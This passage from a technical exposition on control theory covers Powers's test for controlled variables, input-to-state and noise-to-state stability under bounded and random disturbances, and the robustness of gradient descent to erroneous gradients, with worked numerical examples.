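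In principle, a continuous-time controller can spread the amplification over an unlimited range of frequencies, although this is rarely practical. A digital controller must fit it into frequencies below half the sampling rate. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive the discrete-time constraint, which again depends on the unstable modes. For nonlinear systems, Bode's formula applies only to disturbances small enough that the system behaves almost linearly.

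### Powers's test for a controlled variable

So far the target has been known. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), the control theorist William T. Powers asked how an observer could find out which variable a person is controlling, if any. He proposed disturbing a candidate variable and checking whether it moves less than you would expect from the physical situation.

In Powers's experiments, a practised subject used a control stick to hold a bar of light, the cursor, at some height on a screen. The height was the sum of the stick's position and a smooth random disturbance that the computer generated. In one version the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all of them by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one cursor to hold steady, and Powers worked out from the recorded movements which one it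 was.

For each cursor he calculated a stability factor, here as Powers (1989) reprinted it in *Living Control Systems*:

stability factor = 1 − √(V_exp/V_obs).

V_obs is the variance of the cursor's position. V_exp is the variance expected if the stick and the disturbance moved independently, which is the sum of their separate variances. The measure is zero when there is no control and negative when the stick's movements oppose the disturbance.

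Suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 30 mm, the stick's contribution 30.6 mm, and the cursor 6 mm. Then V_exp = 900 + 936 = 1836 and V_obs = 36, so the factor is 1 − √51, or about −6.1. If another cursor has an equally large disturbance that is unrelated to the stick's movements, its V_obs equals V_exp, at 1836, and the factor is zero.

V_exp counts the movements of the stick as well as the disturbance, so it is larger than the variance we would see if the subject did nothing. In the example, the cursor would move with a standard deviation of 30 mm if the stick were at rest, so the subject has reduced its movement fivefold, but the square root in the formula is 7.1. Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, instead divides the variation expected if the subject had done nothing by the observed variation. On this scale, no control is 1 and good control is a large number. The example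 scores 25 when variation is measured as variance.

Powers reports factors of −4 to −9 for controlled cursors. If the cursor's remaining movement is unrelated to the disturbance, as he found it nearly was, then the subjects reduced the movement by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7. He also estimates a loop gain of at least 30 in magnitude, which by itself would mean a reduction by a factor of at least 31. The difference probably comes from the subjects' delays and unsteady hands, since his loop gain describes a system that has had time to settle. For uncontrolled cursors he reports values between −1 and +1 in short runs. The printed formula can't produce +1, because the variance of a sum of two signals is at most twice the sum of their variances, which limits the factor to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

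Powers then covered the cursors with cardboard. Hiding the chosen cursor made the subject lose control of it, but hiding the others had no effect. This step helps exclude variables that are steady for some other reason, such as friction or a stiff spring.

The test doesn't require the observer to know the target. Marken suggests holding the cursor about an inch to one side of the mark. The average error relative to the mark is then large, but the cursor's stability is high, which correctly indicates good control around a different target. Correlations are less helpful. In Powers's experiments, the disturbance's correlation with the controlled cursor was typically below 0.1, while its correlation with the stick was above 0.99 in magnitude, so someone looking only at the cursor might conclude that the disturbance didn't affect it.

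An experimenter can sometimes measure the "did nothing" baseline directly by disabling the feedback. Sontag describes an experiment by Becskei and Serrano (2000) on a bacterial protein that limits its own production. They attached a fluorescent marker to the protein and measured its level in many cells, with the feedback intact, weakened by mutations, or almost entirely disabled. The weaker the feedback, the more the level varied from cell to cell.

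### How a correct number can mislead

A gain usually has units, so the gains of different systems can't always be compared. A spring of stiffness 1000 newtons per metre has a steady gain of one millimetre per newton, and it makes no sense to ask whether this is tighter than a thermostat that lets the room cool by half a degree per kilowatt of heat loss. Sensitivity and Powers's factor avoid this problem because they compare a variable with itself. But they depend on the baseline, so a system can score well simply because it would have been very unstable without feedback. If a distance combines position and velocity, changing the unit of time also changes how much the velocity counts.

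The choice of coordinates can hide control or change its apparent strength. In another of Powers's experiments, subjects kept two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down the screen. Each cursor's position looks uncontrolled, and the control is visible only in the difference between them. Grüne, Wirth and Sontag proved that, outside the exceptional dimensions, suitable coordinates give any ISS system an energy gain of 1. A gain is therefore informative only if someone fixed the coordinates for an independent reason.

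It also matters where the disturbance enters. A thermostat with integral action removes the effect of a window left slightly open, but if its thermometer reads two degrees too high, it keeps the room two degrees too cold. The steady gain is zero for the first disturbance and 1 for the second. *A biology-inspired approach to the positive integral control of positive systems* (2019) describes the same limitation in molecular integral controllers, which can reject constant disturbances to the process they regulate but not disturbances to their own dynamics or to the output. Even disturbances to the process must stay within a certain range, because concentrations can't be negative.

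A proven gain is an upper bound on the true gain, so it can't be compared directly with a measured gain. If one controller is reported with a proven gain of 2.31 and another with a measured gain of 1.155, the systems they control could still be identical damped springs. To show that one system holds its target more tightly than another, you need an upper bound on the first system's gain that is below a lower bound on the second's.

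## Choosing between worst-case and random disturbances

A square wave that switches in step with the oscillation of a lightly damped spring can cause an error 12.7 times the wave's amplitude. Wind gusts and sensor errors are unlikely to match that timing, so this worst-case gain is probably far too pessimistic for them. The alternative is to describe the disturbance by a probability distribution and bound the likely errors. The two approaches can lead to different designs, and sometimes to different conclusions about whether a system tolerates disturbances at all.

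### One marble, two scaling laws

For the marble dx/dt = −ax + d, a disturbance of size at most D leaves an error of at most D/a. For the random version, let B(t) be *Brownian motion*, a random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a variance equal to the length of the interval. The marble now follows

dx = −ax dt + σ dB,

where σ is the intensity of the noise. Engineers call this kind of disturbance *white noise*. In the long run x has a normal distribution around the target, with standard deviation σ/√(2a).

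| Pull a | Largest error, D = 1 | Standard deviation, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Quadrupling the pull quarters the worst-case error but only halves the random one. The effect of a push on the marble fades over a time of about 1/a. A steady push moves the marble by about D/a in that time. Random pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only like the square root of the time, to about σ/√a. A stronger pull shortens the time over which pushes add up, which helps less when they were already partly cancelling during that time.

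The two entries of 0.5 in the top row also mean different things. A marble that starts at the target never goes beyond 0.5 under the bounded disturbance, but it spends about a third of its time beyond 0.5 under the noise.

### Why the ISS bound is empty for white noise

White noise averaged over an interval of length h has standard deviation σ/√h, which is 10σ for a hundredth of a time unit and 1000σ for a millionth. This grows without limit as h shrinks, so the noise has no finite peak to put into γ(‖d‖∞). Mateos-Núñez and Cortés (2015), in *pth moment noise-to-state stability of stochastic differential equations with persistent noise*, show that white noise isn't an admissible input. The integral of a disturbance that ISS allows travels a finite total distance up and down in any finite time, but the integral of white noise is a Brownian path, which travels an infinite distance.

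In discrete time, Gaussian noise is an ordinary sequence of numbers, but over an endless run its peak is infinite with probability 1. You could cut off the distribution at five standard deviations and then apply ISS, but the bound must then allow for a five-sigma disturbance in the same direction at every step. For x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + w_k, where w has standard deviation 1, the bound on the lasting error is 50, while the standard deviation of x is 2.3.

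### Noise-to-state stability

Deng, Krstić and Williams (2001), in *Stabilization of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise of Unknown Covariance*, replaced the peak of the noise by the peak of its covariance. Their systems have the form

dx = f(x) dt + g(x)Σ(t) dB,

where the matrix Σ(t) sets the strength of the noise and may change over time. Let S be the largest size that the covariance ΣΣᵀ reaches. The system is *noise-to-state stable* (NSS) in probability if, for every ε between 0 and 1, there are functions β of class KL and γ of class K such that, from every start and at every time t,

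|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(S) with probability at least 1 − ε.

Both functions may depend on ε. For the marble, S = σ² and γ(S) = 1.96·√(S/(2a)) works at 95 per cent confidence.

*Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2025) states the definition with a size function instead of the distance. It also adds a version for systems that large noise can destabilize, called *small-covariance NSS*, that requires the bound only when S stays below some ceiling. *Integral NSS*, an earlier notion, replaces γ(S) with the integral of γ(|ΣΣᵀ|) over time, as integral ISS does for ordinary disturbances.

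The Lyapunov test resembles the one for ISS, with one additional term. Over a short time h, noise moves the marble by σ√h·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. This changes x² by 2xσ√h·Z + σ²h·Z². The first part averages to zero. The second averages to σ²h, which is proportional to h, just like the effect of the pull. An ordinary disturbance moves the marble by about d·h, and the square of that is negligible. So noise raises the average of V wherever V curves upward, even though it pushes equally in both directions. *Itô's formula* turns this into an expected rate of change,

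LV = ∇V·f + ½·trace(ΣᵀgᵀHgΣ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V. Cui and colleagues' test is

LV ≤ −α(V) + γ(|ΣΣᵀ|).

If α is of class K∞, the system is NSS, and if α levels off, it is small-covariance NSS. If α is only continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere, the system is integral NSS. For the marble, taking V = x² gives LV = −2ax² + σ², so the mean of x² settles at σ²/(2a), as in the table.

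### Where the two models disagree about stability

Earlier, the system dx/dt = −x/√(1 + x²) + d tolerated only disturbances below 1, because its pull never reaches 1. With white noise instead of d, V = x² gives

LV = −2x²/√(1 + x²) + σ².

The first term grows in size without limit, so the system is noise-to-state stable (NSS) however strong the noise is. Even a weak pull toward the target outweighs the random pushes in the long run, because they don't keep the same direction. At σ = 3, the system's average distance from the target is about 4.7.

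The system whose pull is x/(1 + x²) had no safe level of constant disturbance. For white noise, LV = −2x²/(1 + x²) + σ², and the noise is tolerable as long as σ² is below 2. Even then, the state can stray far from the target. At σ = 1, the long-run probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), so the state is within 1 of the target half the time but beyond 100 for 0.6 per cent of the time, and its average distance from the target is infinite.

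Because of the second-derivative term, NSS also lacks a convenient property of ISS. Every ISS system has a V with dV/dt ≤ −V + σ(|d|), which one can find by making a given V steeper. Steepening V also increases its second derivative, and Mateos-Núñez and Cortés warn that the method doesn't carry over directly to noise. Fang and Gao (2016), in *Time Average Analysis for Exponential Noise-to-State Stability System*, nevertheless state that every NSS system has such a V. The system with the saturating pull is a counterexample. If it had such a V, the probability of still being far from the target at time t would fall exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the noise level σ. But with a pull below 1, that rate is at most 1/(2σ²), which goes to zero as the noise grows.

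### How loose the general theorem is

Cui and colleagues' proof also gives a radius. In the long run, with probability at least 1 − ε,

V(x(t)) ≤ (2/ε)·α⁻¹(c·γ(S)),

where c is any number above 1. The factor 2/ε comes from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. The proof uses half of ε for the approach to the target and half for what happens afterwards.

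At 95 per cent confidence, 2/ε is 40. For the marble, with c close to 1, the theorem bounds x² by 40 times the variance of x, so |x| is below 6.3 standard deviations. The true 95 per cent range is 1.96 standard deviations. A normal variable goes beyond 6.3 standard deviations about once in four billion draws, so the bound is far looser than 95 per cent confidence requires. A steeper V gives a tighter bound. If s is the standard deviation, exp(x²/(4s²)) has a long-run mean of √2, and Markov's inequality then gives a radius of 3.7 standard deviations. This radius also grows much more slowly as ε shrinks.

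When α levels off, the printed radius can instead be too small. For the pull x/(1 + x²) with σ = 1, the printed radius is about 6.3, but the state is beyond 6.3 about 10 per cent of the time, twice as often as the theorem allows. The correct 95 per cent radius is 12.7. The proof relies on a bound for the mean of V, and here the mean of x² is infinite. Mateos-Núñez and Cortés avoid this by requiring α to be convex, a condition the marble meets.

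### One moment or the whole run

The NSS bound holds at each time separately. Cui and colleagues write in their introduction that trajectories "enter (and remain in)" a neighbourhood of the target, but the definition doesn't promise the second part. A marble that is within its 95 per cent range at any chosen moment still leaves that range again and again. For a = 2 and σ = 1, starting at the target:

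| Distance | Long-run share of time beyond it | Average time until the first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.006% | about 500 |
| 3 | 0.0000002% | about 7 million |

Over a long enough run, the marble crosses every level with probability 1. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) give a short proof for discrete-time systems with additive Gaussian noise in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*. If the undisturbed system maps a ball of radius B into itself, then at every step there is the same positive chance p that the noise exceeds 2B, which throws the state out of the ball from any point inside. The chance of staying inside for K steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^K, which tends to zero as K grows.

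A whole-run guarantee needs a time limit. Culbertson and colleagues define *ISS in probability* to mean that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the ISS bound holds at every one of the first K steps. The gain may depend on K and ε. They prove this property from the average decrease of V, using an inequality for the maximum of a random process. In simulations of a two-legged robot on ground with random step heights, the method gave useful guarantees for a larger range of steps than the worst-case ISS bound, which assumes the worst terrain throughout. *Probabilistically Input-to-State Stable Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2024) proves the same finite-run property for a controller that plans ahead and has a backup controller.

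You can also convert a per-step bound into a whole-run bound by adding up the chances of failure. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 steps, each step can have at most a 0.00005 probability of failure. If the error is Gaussian, this only widens the range from 1.96 to 4.1 standard deviations. With the general factor 2/ε, it would widen to 200.

Fang and Gao object that a bound at a given time doesn't remove the worry about an extreme event. They instead bound the share of time that a single endless run spends near the target. An operator can use this bound to judge how often the system will be out of range, but not how far out it will go.

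### Designing for the average or for the worst case

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimizes an average penalty under random noise. H-infinity control limits the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, which is the square of the peak gain. We can compare the two using a marble with no pull of its own. The controller supplies u = −ax, and the penalty is x² + u² per unit of time.

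| Pull a | Average cost under noise, σ = 1 | Largest ratio of total cost to ∫d² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 1.06 |

LQG control gives a = 1. Doubling the pull to a = 2 raises the average cost by a quarter but cuts the largest ratio from 2 to 1.25. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely a long push in one direction is. Under the Gaussian model, such a push is very unlikely.

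The LQG choice doesn't depend on σ. Deng and colleagues explain that this is because V is quadratic for a linear system, so its second derivative is constant and noise adds the same amount to the cost whatever the controller does. In a nonlinear system the added amount varies with the state, so the designer can't ignore the noise level. When that level is unknown, they propose treating the covariance as an opponent in a game that is penalized for making the noise larger. Their controller then guards against the worst covariance, although the noise itself stays random.

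The main argument for H-infinity control is that it can protect against errors in the model. In 1978 John Doyle showed that an LQG controller that has to estimate the state from noisy measurements can have an arbitrarily small stability margin, so a slight error in the assumed strength of its actuator may make the loop unstable. Such an error produces a disturbance that depends on the state, which independent noise cannot represent. An H-infinity bound can guarantee stability for every stable model error up to a certain size. LQG control is more suitable when the model is accurate and the noise is random, because a worst-case controller then performs worse on average in order to guard against a signal that almost never occurs.

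The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent take a position between these two. Their decision-maker has a probability model but suspects that it is only approximately right. An imagined opponent may change the model, subject to a penalty that measures how easily data would reveal the change. Suppose the noise on the marble with a = 2 and σ = 1 hides a steady push of 0.2, which shifts the average position by 0.1. Someone who records the motion perfectly for 25 time units, and considers both models equally likely beforehand, will still pick the wrong one 31 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 270 time units. Hansen and Sargent argue that a sensible policy should do well under every model that can't yet be ruled out from the data, and needn't prepare for disturbances that anyone would have noticed. Their approach adds a parameter, the size of the penalty, which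 they suggest setting by error rates like these.

### Arbitrary disturbances, judged in hindsight

Online nonstochastic control, the subject of Hazan and Singh's *Introduction to Online Control* (2022), allows arbitrary disturbances but defines success differently. In the system x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, an adversary chooses the disturbances w_t and the cost of each step, and the controller learns them as it goes. The controller is judged by its *regret*, which is its total cost minus the total cost of the best policy from some fixed class, chosen in hindsight.

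A controller that learns the pattern of the disturbance can do better than the fixed controller with the smallest worst-case gain. Let x_{t+1} = u_t + w_t with u_t = −Kx_t. The worst-case gain is 1/(1 − |K|) for |K| < 1, which is smallest at K = 0, where the controller does nothing. If w is always 1, K = 0.9 reduces the long-run error from 1 to 0.53. If w alternates between 1 and −1, K = 0.9 increases the error from 1 to 10, while K = −0.9 reduces it to 0.53.

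*The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret after T steps grows like T^(2/3) against all linear policies, even if A and B are unknown at the start. Regret per step therefore shrinks like T^(−1/3). The error can still be large when regret is low. For example, if independent coin tosses set w to 1 or −1, no controller can predict it and the typical error is at least 1, but the regret can be negligible because the best linear policy does no better.

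The comparison is also weak if every policy in the class performs poorly. Hebbar and Langbort (2025), in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, point out that linear controllers can perform very poorly when the costs are not quadratic. For instance, with cost |x − 1|, no disturbance and x starting at 0, every linear controller leaves x at 0, but a constant input can hold it at 1. They compare with the best constant input instead. Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, extend this to the steady states that a linear controller plus a constant can reach, with regret growing like √T. In a changing environment, every fixed policy may perform poorly, so *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021) compares with policies that change over time.

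### How to choose

The choice depends first on whether the disturbance can respond to the system's state. An attacker, a competitor or another controller may push hardest when the state is already far from the target, and so may an error in the model. Independent noise does not respond to the state, so a guarantee proved only for such noise does not cover these cases, and ISS or an H-infinity bound is safer.

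If the disturbance doesn't respond, compare how long it keeps its direction with how long the system takes to recover. Suppose d is random with standard deviation s, and its correlation with its own past fades like exp(−t/τ). The marble's long-run variance is then

s²τ / (a(1 + aτ)).

If τ is much longer than the recovery time 1/a, the standard deviation is close to s/a, which is the worst-case formula with s in place of D. If τ is much shorter, the standard deviation is close to s·√(τ/a), as for white noise. Raising a from 2 to 8 divides the error by 3.9 when τ = 10 and by 2.1 when τ = 0.01. Successive errors in a gradient estimate may be nearly independent if each comes from a fresh random sample, but a bias in the estimator persists and should be treated as a bounded disturbance.

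Which probability you need depends on the harm a rare large error does. If the harm grows with the square of the error and accumulates over time, the variance is enough, provided it is finite. Suppose instead that there is a wall 2 units from the target on each side, and one collision destroys the machine. The marble with a = 2 and σ = 1 would spend only 0.006 per cent of its time beyond that distance if the walls were absent, but its first collision comes after about 500 time units on average. That machine needs either a whole-run bound for its planned lifetime, or a disturbance with a firm physical limit and an ISS bound.

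Many disturbances have a bounded part and a random part. For the marble, their effects add. The bounded part moves the average position at most D/a from the target, and the random part scatters the position around that average with standard deviation σ/√(2a). With D = σ = 1, these two quantities are equal at a = 2. At a = 50 they are 0.02 and 0.1, so most of the remaining error in a strongly controlled system comes from the noise.

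## Gradient methods whose gradients are wrong

Gradient descent minimizes a cost J(z) by repeatedly moving z a short way in the direction in which J falls fastest. That direction is minus the gradient ∇J, the vector of J's slopes. In practice the gradient is seldom exact. The computer rounds numbers, works from a random sample of the data or estimates slopes from noisy measurements, and an attacker may tamper with the result. With an error e, one step becomes

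z⁺ = z − η(∇J(z) + e),

where η is the step size and z⁺ the next value of z. This is a disturbed system whose target is the minimizer z*, and an obvious candidate for V is the excess cost J(z) − J*, where J* is the minimum.

### From the flow to the algorithm

In 2021 Sontag treated gradient errors as an ISS disturbance, mainly for the gradient flow dz/dt = −η∇J(z) + e, which gradient descent approximates when its steps are tiny. He also considered descent with a line search, which tries many step lengths along the estimated direction and keeps the best. An error can stall this search. For example, if J = z²/2, z = 0.3 and e = −0.5, the estimated gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The search then tries only larger values of z, which all raise the cost, so z stays at 0.3. This happens only when |z| is below |e|, so a stalled z is still within |e| of the minimum.

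Sontag's motivating problem was the *linear-quadratic regulator*, in which one looks for the feedback gain that minimizes a quadratic cost. The earlier example of a controller u = −kx for dx/dt = x + u is the simplest case. Its cost and slope are

J(k) = (k² + 1)/(2(k − 1)), J′(k) = 1/2 − 1/(k − 1)².

The gain k must stay above 1, and its best value is 1 + √2. As k grows, the cost grows without bound, but its slope never reaches 1/2. A constant error of −1/2 in the slope therefore drives k to infinity, so the gradient flow can't be input-to-state stable (ISS).

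Sontag had stated that the regulator's gradient grows without bound as the cost does, which would have made the flow ISS. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2024), in *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows*, corrected this with the same one-dimensional example and proved small-disturbance ISS instead. A 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues introduced the discrete-time version of that property and extended the result to gradient descent with finite steps.

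### Why the cost keeps falling

The 2025 theorem makes three assumptions about J on an open set of allowed values, which must be a continuously deformed copy of the whole space:

- J has a single minimizer, and J − J* is a size function, so the cost goes to infinity at the edge of the set and far away.
- On the set where the cost is at most h, the gradient changes by at most L(h) per unit of distance.
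- For some function α of class K, |∇J(z)| ≥ α(J(z) − J*). This is the *K-PL condition*.

The step size must lie between some positive minimum and 1/L(J(z)).

Suppose first that one constant L covers the whole space. The cost after a step is then at most what the current slope predicts, plus L/2 times the square of the distance moved:

J(z⁺) ≤ J(z) − η∇J·(∇J + e) + (Lη²/2)·|∇J + e|².

Since ηL ≤ 1, we can replace Lη² by η in the last term. When we expand the square, the products of ∇J and e cancel, which leaves

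J(z⁺) ≤ J(z) − (η/2)·|∇J|² + (η/2)·|e|².

The gradient drains the excess cost and the error refills it, as in the dissipation form. If |e| is at most half of α(J − J*), the K-PL condition gives

J(z⁺) ≤ J(z) − (3η/8)·α(J(z) − J*)².

This proves small-disturbance ISS, since α is exactly the kind of margin that the definition needs.

If L depends on the cost, the argument has a gap, because L(J(z)) applies only where the cost is at most J(z), and the step might end outside that region. Cui and colleagues close this gap by following the straight line from z towards z⁺. The cost falls at first. Let s be the step length at which it first returns to J(z). The line stays inside the region up to that point, so the inequality above holds there. If s were below 1/L, the inequality would put the cost at s strictly below J(z), a contradiction. So s is at least 1/L. The actual step is at most 1/L, so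 it stays inside the region.

The paper reads off both a ceiling and a radius. If the peak error ‖e‖∞ is below half the upper limit of α, the excess cost ends at or below

α⁻¹(2‖e‖∞).

The factor of two is the usual slack in Lyapunov proofs. With a single L, the radius is actually α⁻¹(‖e‖∞). The cost falls wherever the gradient is larger than the error. Where the gradient has a smaller size g, one step can raise the cost by at most (‖e‖∞² − g²)/(2L), and the cost must rise by at least that amount along an uphill path before the gradient's size reaches ‖e‖∞.

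### How steep the cost has to be

The original condition, which Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published in 1963, is |∇J|² ≥ c(J − J*) for a constant c. It doesn't require J to be convex, but it does force every point with zero gradient to be a minimizer. In the K-PL notation, α(r) = √(cr). Cui and colleagues obtain a different guarantee for each way of weakening it:

| Lower bound on the gradient | Guarantee under bounded errors | Example |
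|---|---|---|
| Classical PL, √(cr) | ISS, with an exponentially fading start | z²/2 |
| Class K∞ | ISS | z⁴/4 |
| Class K | Small-disturbance ISS | The regulator |
| Positive away from zero | Integral ISS | ln(1 + z²) |

Classical PL also gives the simplest bound. Each step multiplies the excess cost by at most 1 − ηc/2 and adds at most (η/2)·‖e‖∞², so the lasting excess cost is at most ‖e‖∞²/c. For z²/2, c is 2, so |z| is at most ‖e‖∞ in the limit, with equality when the error is constant.

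The cost z⁴/4 is much flatter near its minimum than z²/2. Its gradient has size |z|³ = (4J)^(3/4), which grows without bound but is too small near zero for the classical condition. For gradient errors of up to 0.001, the theorem bounds the lasting displacement by ∛0.002, about 0.126. The true worst case is 0.1, a hundred times the error, because the gradient at 0.1 is only 0.001. On z²/2, the same error leaves a displacement of 0.001. The larger displacement is less serious if only the cost matters, since a displacement of 0.1 raises z⁴/4 by just 0.000025.

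This example also needs a cap on the step size, which the paper omits. Cui and colleagues state that descent on z⁴/4 is ISS for any step size up to 1/L(J(z)), which here is 1/(3z²). At z = 0.001 that permits a step size of about 333,000, so a gradient error of 0.001 moves z by about 333. This distance grows as z gets closer to the minimum, so the ISS bound fails for steps chosen at this limit. A cap of 1 is enough to restore the radius of 0.1 for errors up to 0.001. The proof shows that descent approaches from outside, but a step that starts near the minimum can leave the region where L(J(z)) applies.

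The gradient of ln(1 + z²) is 2z/(1 + z²), which peaks at z = 1 and then shrinks toward zero as z grows. Gradient descent on this function with step size 1 is the discrete system from earlier, which is integral ISS but still diverges under a small constant disturbance if it starts far enough from zero.

### Smaller steps help against noise, not against bias

The radius above doesn't contain η. For errors that may be the worst possible, that is correct, and z²/2 shows why. One step is

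z⁺ = (1 − η)z − ηe.

An error's contribution starts at η times its size and is multiplied by 1 − η at every later step. The weights η, η(1 − η), η(1 − η)² and so on add up to 1 for every η between 0 and 1. So errors of size at most 1 can hold z at a distance of 1 whether the step size is 0.1 or 0.01, though they take longer to push it there when the step is smaller.

If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, their variances add instead. The squared weights sum to η/(2 − η), so the long-run standard deviation is √(η/(2 − η)).

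| Step size | Steps to halve a starting error | Worst case, errors up to 1 | Standard deviation, independent errors of variance 1 | Typical error with an added bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last column is the root-mean-square distance from the minimum when the same random errors also have a mean of 0.1. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 halves this distance. A further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps but barely decreases the distance, because the remaining error is bias. Averaging ten samples at each step of size 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.073, about the same as a step size of 0.01 with single samples, and uses roughly the same number of samples for the same recovery. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias either.

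Another option is to shrink the steps during the run. With step size 1/k at step k, z is minus the average of all the errors so far, so random errors eventually average out. But the algorithm also recovers more and more slowly. If a disturbance moves z after 10,000 steps, halving the displacement takes another 10,000. The theorem doesn't cover this schedule because it requires step sizes to stay above a fixed positive minimum.

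All of this assumes that the error is inside the bracket, where the step size multiplies it. If a fault changes z directly, smaller steps make things worse. In Flint's square-root program, the fault adds 0.001 to the guess on every pass and the step size is also 0.001, so the fault acts like a gradient error of 1 and the guess settles near 1.473. With the same fault and a step size of 0.0001, it acts like an error of 10 and the guess settles near 1.83. The 2024 theorem about flows also puts the error outside the bracket, so its ceiling is proportional to η.

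### Errors that shrink near the minimum

Some errors fade as the algorithm approaches its target. Cui and colleagues show that if

|e|² ≤ ¼·α(J − J*)² + r,

then only r counts as a disturbance. The rest slows the descent and leaves no lasting error. On z²/2, for instance, an estimate that is always 30 per cent too small just converges more slowly.

Gradient errors matter in *bilevel* optimization, where each evaluation of the outer gradient requires solving another minimization problem. In 2023, Torbjørn Cunis and Ilya Kolmanovsky used ISS to study what happens if the inner solver stops early. As a small example, suppose the outer objective is z²/2 and the algorithm can't access its gradient z directly, so it uses an inner solver whose answer y approaches z. At each outer step, the solver halves its remaining error and stops.

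If the solver continues from its last answer, the inner and outer errors both converge to zero. With η = 0.1, they shrink in the long run to about 0.89 of their previous size at each step. If the solver restarts from the same guess y₀ each time, then y = (z + y₀)/2, and the outer loop stops where y = 0, at z = −y₀. The inner solver does equal work in both cases, but its error does not go to zero when it restarts. To bring the lasting error down to about 1 per cent of y₀, the restarted solver would have to remove 99 per cent of its error on every call.

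### The regulator

For a general regulator the system is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the controller is u = −Kx with a matrix K, and the running cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The allowed set contains every K that makes the controlled system stable. Cui and colleagues proved that the cost satisfies the K-PL condition with

α(r) = r/(b₁r + b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ depend on the system and on its optimal controller. Since α levels off at 1/b₁, descent tolerates any error below 1/(2b₁).

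In the one-dimensional example, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = √2/2, so the guaranteed ceiling on the error is 1/4, while the flow's true ceiling is 1/2. Under a constant error that shifts the slope by −c, the gain settles at 1 + 1/√(1/2 − c). The best gain is 2.41, and the error raises it to 2.58 for c = 0.1, 4.16 for c = 0.4 and 11 for c = 0.49. An error in the other direction lowers the gain but can't push it below 1, because the slope steepens without bound as the gain approaches 1.

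The theorem's radius is much looser than these numbers. For errors up to 0.1 it allows an excess cost of 0.24, so the gain could be anywhere between 1.8 and 3.5. The actual excess cost is at most 0.009. Much of the difference arises because α is proportional to r near zero, while the true gradient is proportional to √r. Cui and colleagues also describe a form that matches the gradient's shape for both small and large r, √(θ₁r/(r + θ₂)). In this example, the valid choice θ₁ = 1/4 and θ₂ = 0.28 lowers the bound to 0.053. Removing the unneeded factor of two would lower it to 0.012.

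A slope that levels off also makes descent slow. From a gain of 101 with step size 0.01, each step lowers the gain by about 0.005, so it takes around 20,000 steps to come within 0.1 of the optimum. The *natural gradient* rescales the slope to fit the geometry of the problem. Here it multiplies J′(k) by 2(k − 1), which gives

(k − 1) − 2/(k − 1).

Far out, this grows in proportion to k, and the same journey takes about 520 steps.

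The natural gradient also seems more robust when a constant error is added directly to it, because the error can't drive the gain to infinity. But if the algorithm estimates the ordinary slope and then rescales it, the rescaling also multiplies the error by 2(k − 1), and an error of 1/2 can again drive the gain to infinity.

### The cart-pole simulation

Cui and colleagues tested plain descent, the natural gradient and the *Gauss-Newton* method, which also divides by an approximate curvature of the cost. They used a standard exercise in control, a cart that balances a pole. The cart weighs 1 kg and the pole 0.1 kg, the equations are linearized around the upright position, and the controller has four gains. All three methods used a step size of 0.01 and started from the same stabilizing controller.

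They added σ times a sum of 100 sine waves with random frequencies to each component of the update direction. At σ = 1, plain descent came close to the optimal gains after about 15,000 iterations and stayed near them. The other two methods needed about 500. At σ = 20, all three ended early because the gains no longer stabilized the system.

These results are consistent with small-disturbance ISS, as Cui and colleagues say, but they don't help much in locating the ceiling on disturbance size. A sum of 100 unit sine waves has a standard deviation of about 7, so the four errors together have a typical size of about 14 even at σ = 1. The formula for b₁ puts the guaranteed ceiling for plain descent on this system at 0.14 or less, so the errors in the successful run were about a hundred times larger than the theorem allows. The run probably succeeded because the sine waves keep changing sign and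 largely cancel over many small steps, as independent errors do, so a steady error of the same size would be a much harder test.

The failures at σ = 20 also differ from the one the saturating slope predicts. In the one-dimensional flow, too large an error makes the gain drift to infinity, but the gain still stabilizes the system. In the simulation, the gains crossed the edge of the stabilizing set. The flow can't cross the edge because the cost is infinite there, but a finite step can jump over it. The step size in the theorem prevents such jumps by shrinking as L grows near the edge, whereas the simulation's step was fixed at 0.01.

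We also can't conclude much from the similar speed of the two faster methods, because the cart-pole has one input and R = 1, which makes the natural gradient exactly twice the Gauss-Newton direction.

### Random errors and momentum

For random errors, the 2025 paper on noise-to-state stability studies the flow with white noise,

dz = −∇J dt + Σ dB,

which physicists call *overdamped Langevin dynamics*. It approximates descent with small steps. If each component of the gradient has independent errors of variance s², then ΣΣᵀ is ηs² times the identity. An upper limit on the covariance is thus also an upper limit on the step size for a given quality of gradient.

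With the excess cost as V, Itô's formula adds a term for the curvature of J. If z has n components and L limits the curvature everywhere, then

LV ≤ −α(V)² + (nL/2)·‖ΣΣᵀ‖.

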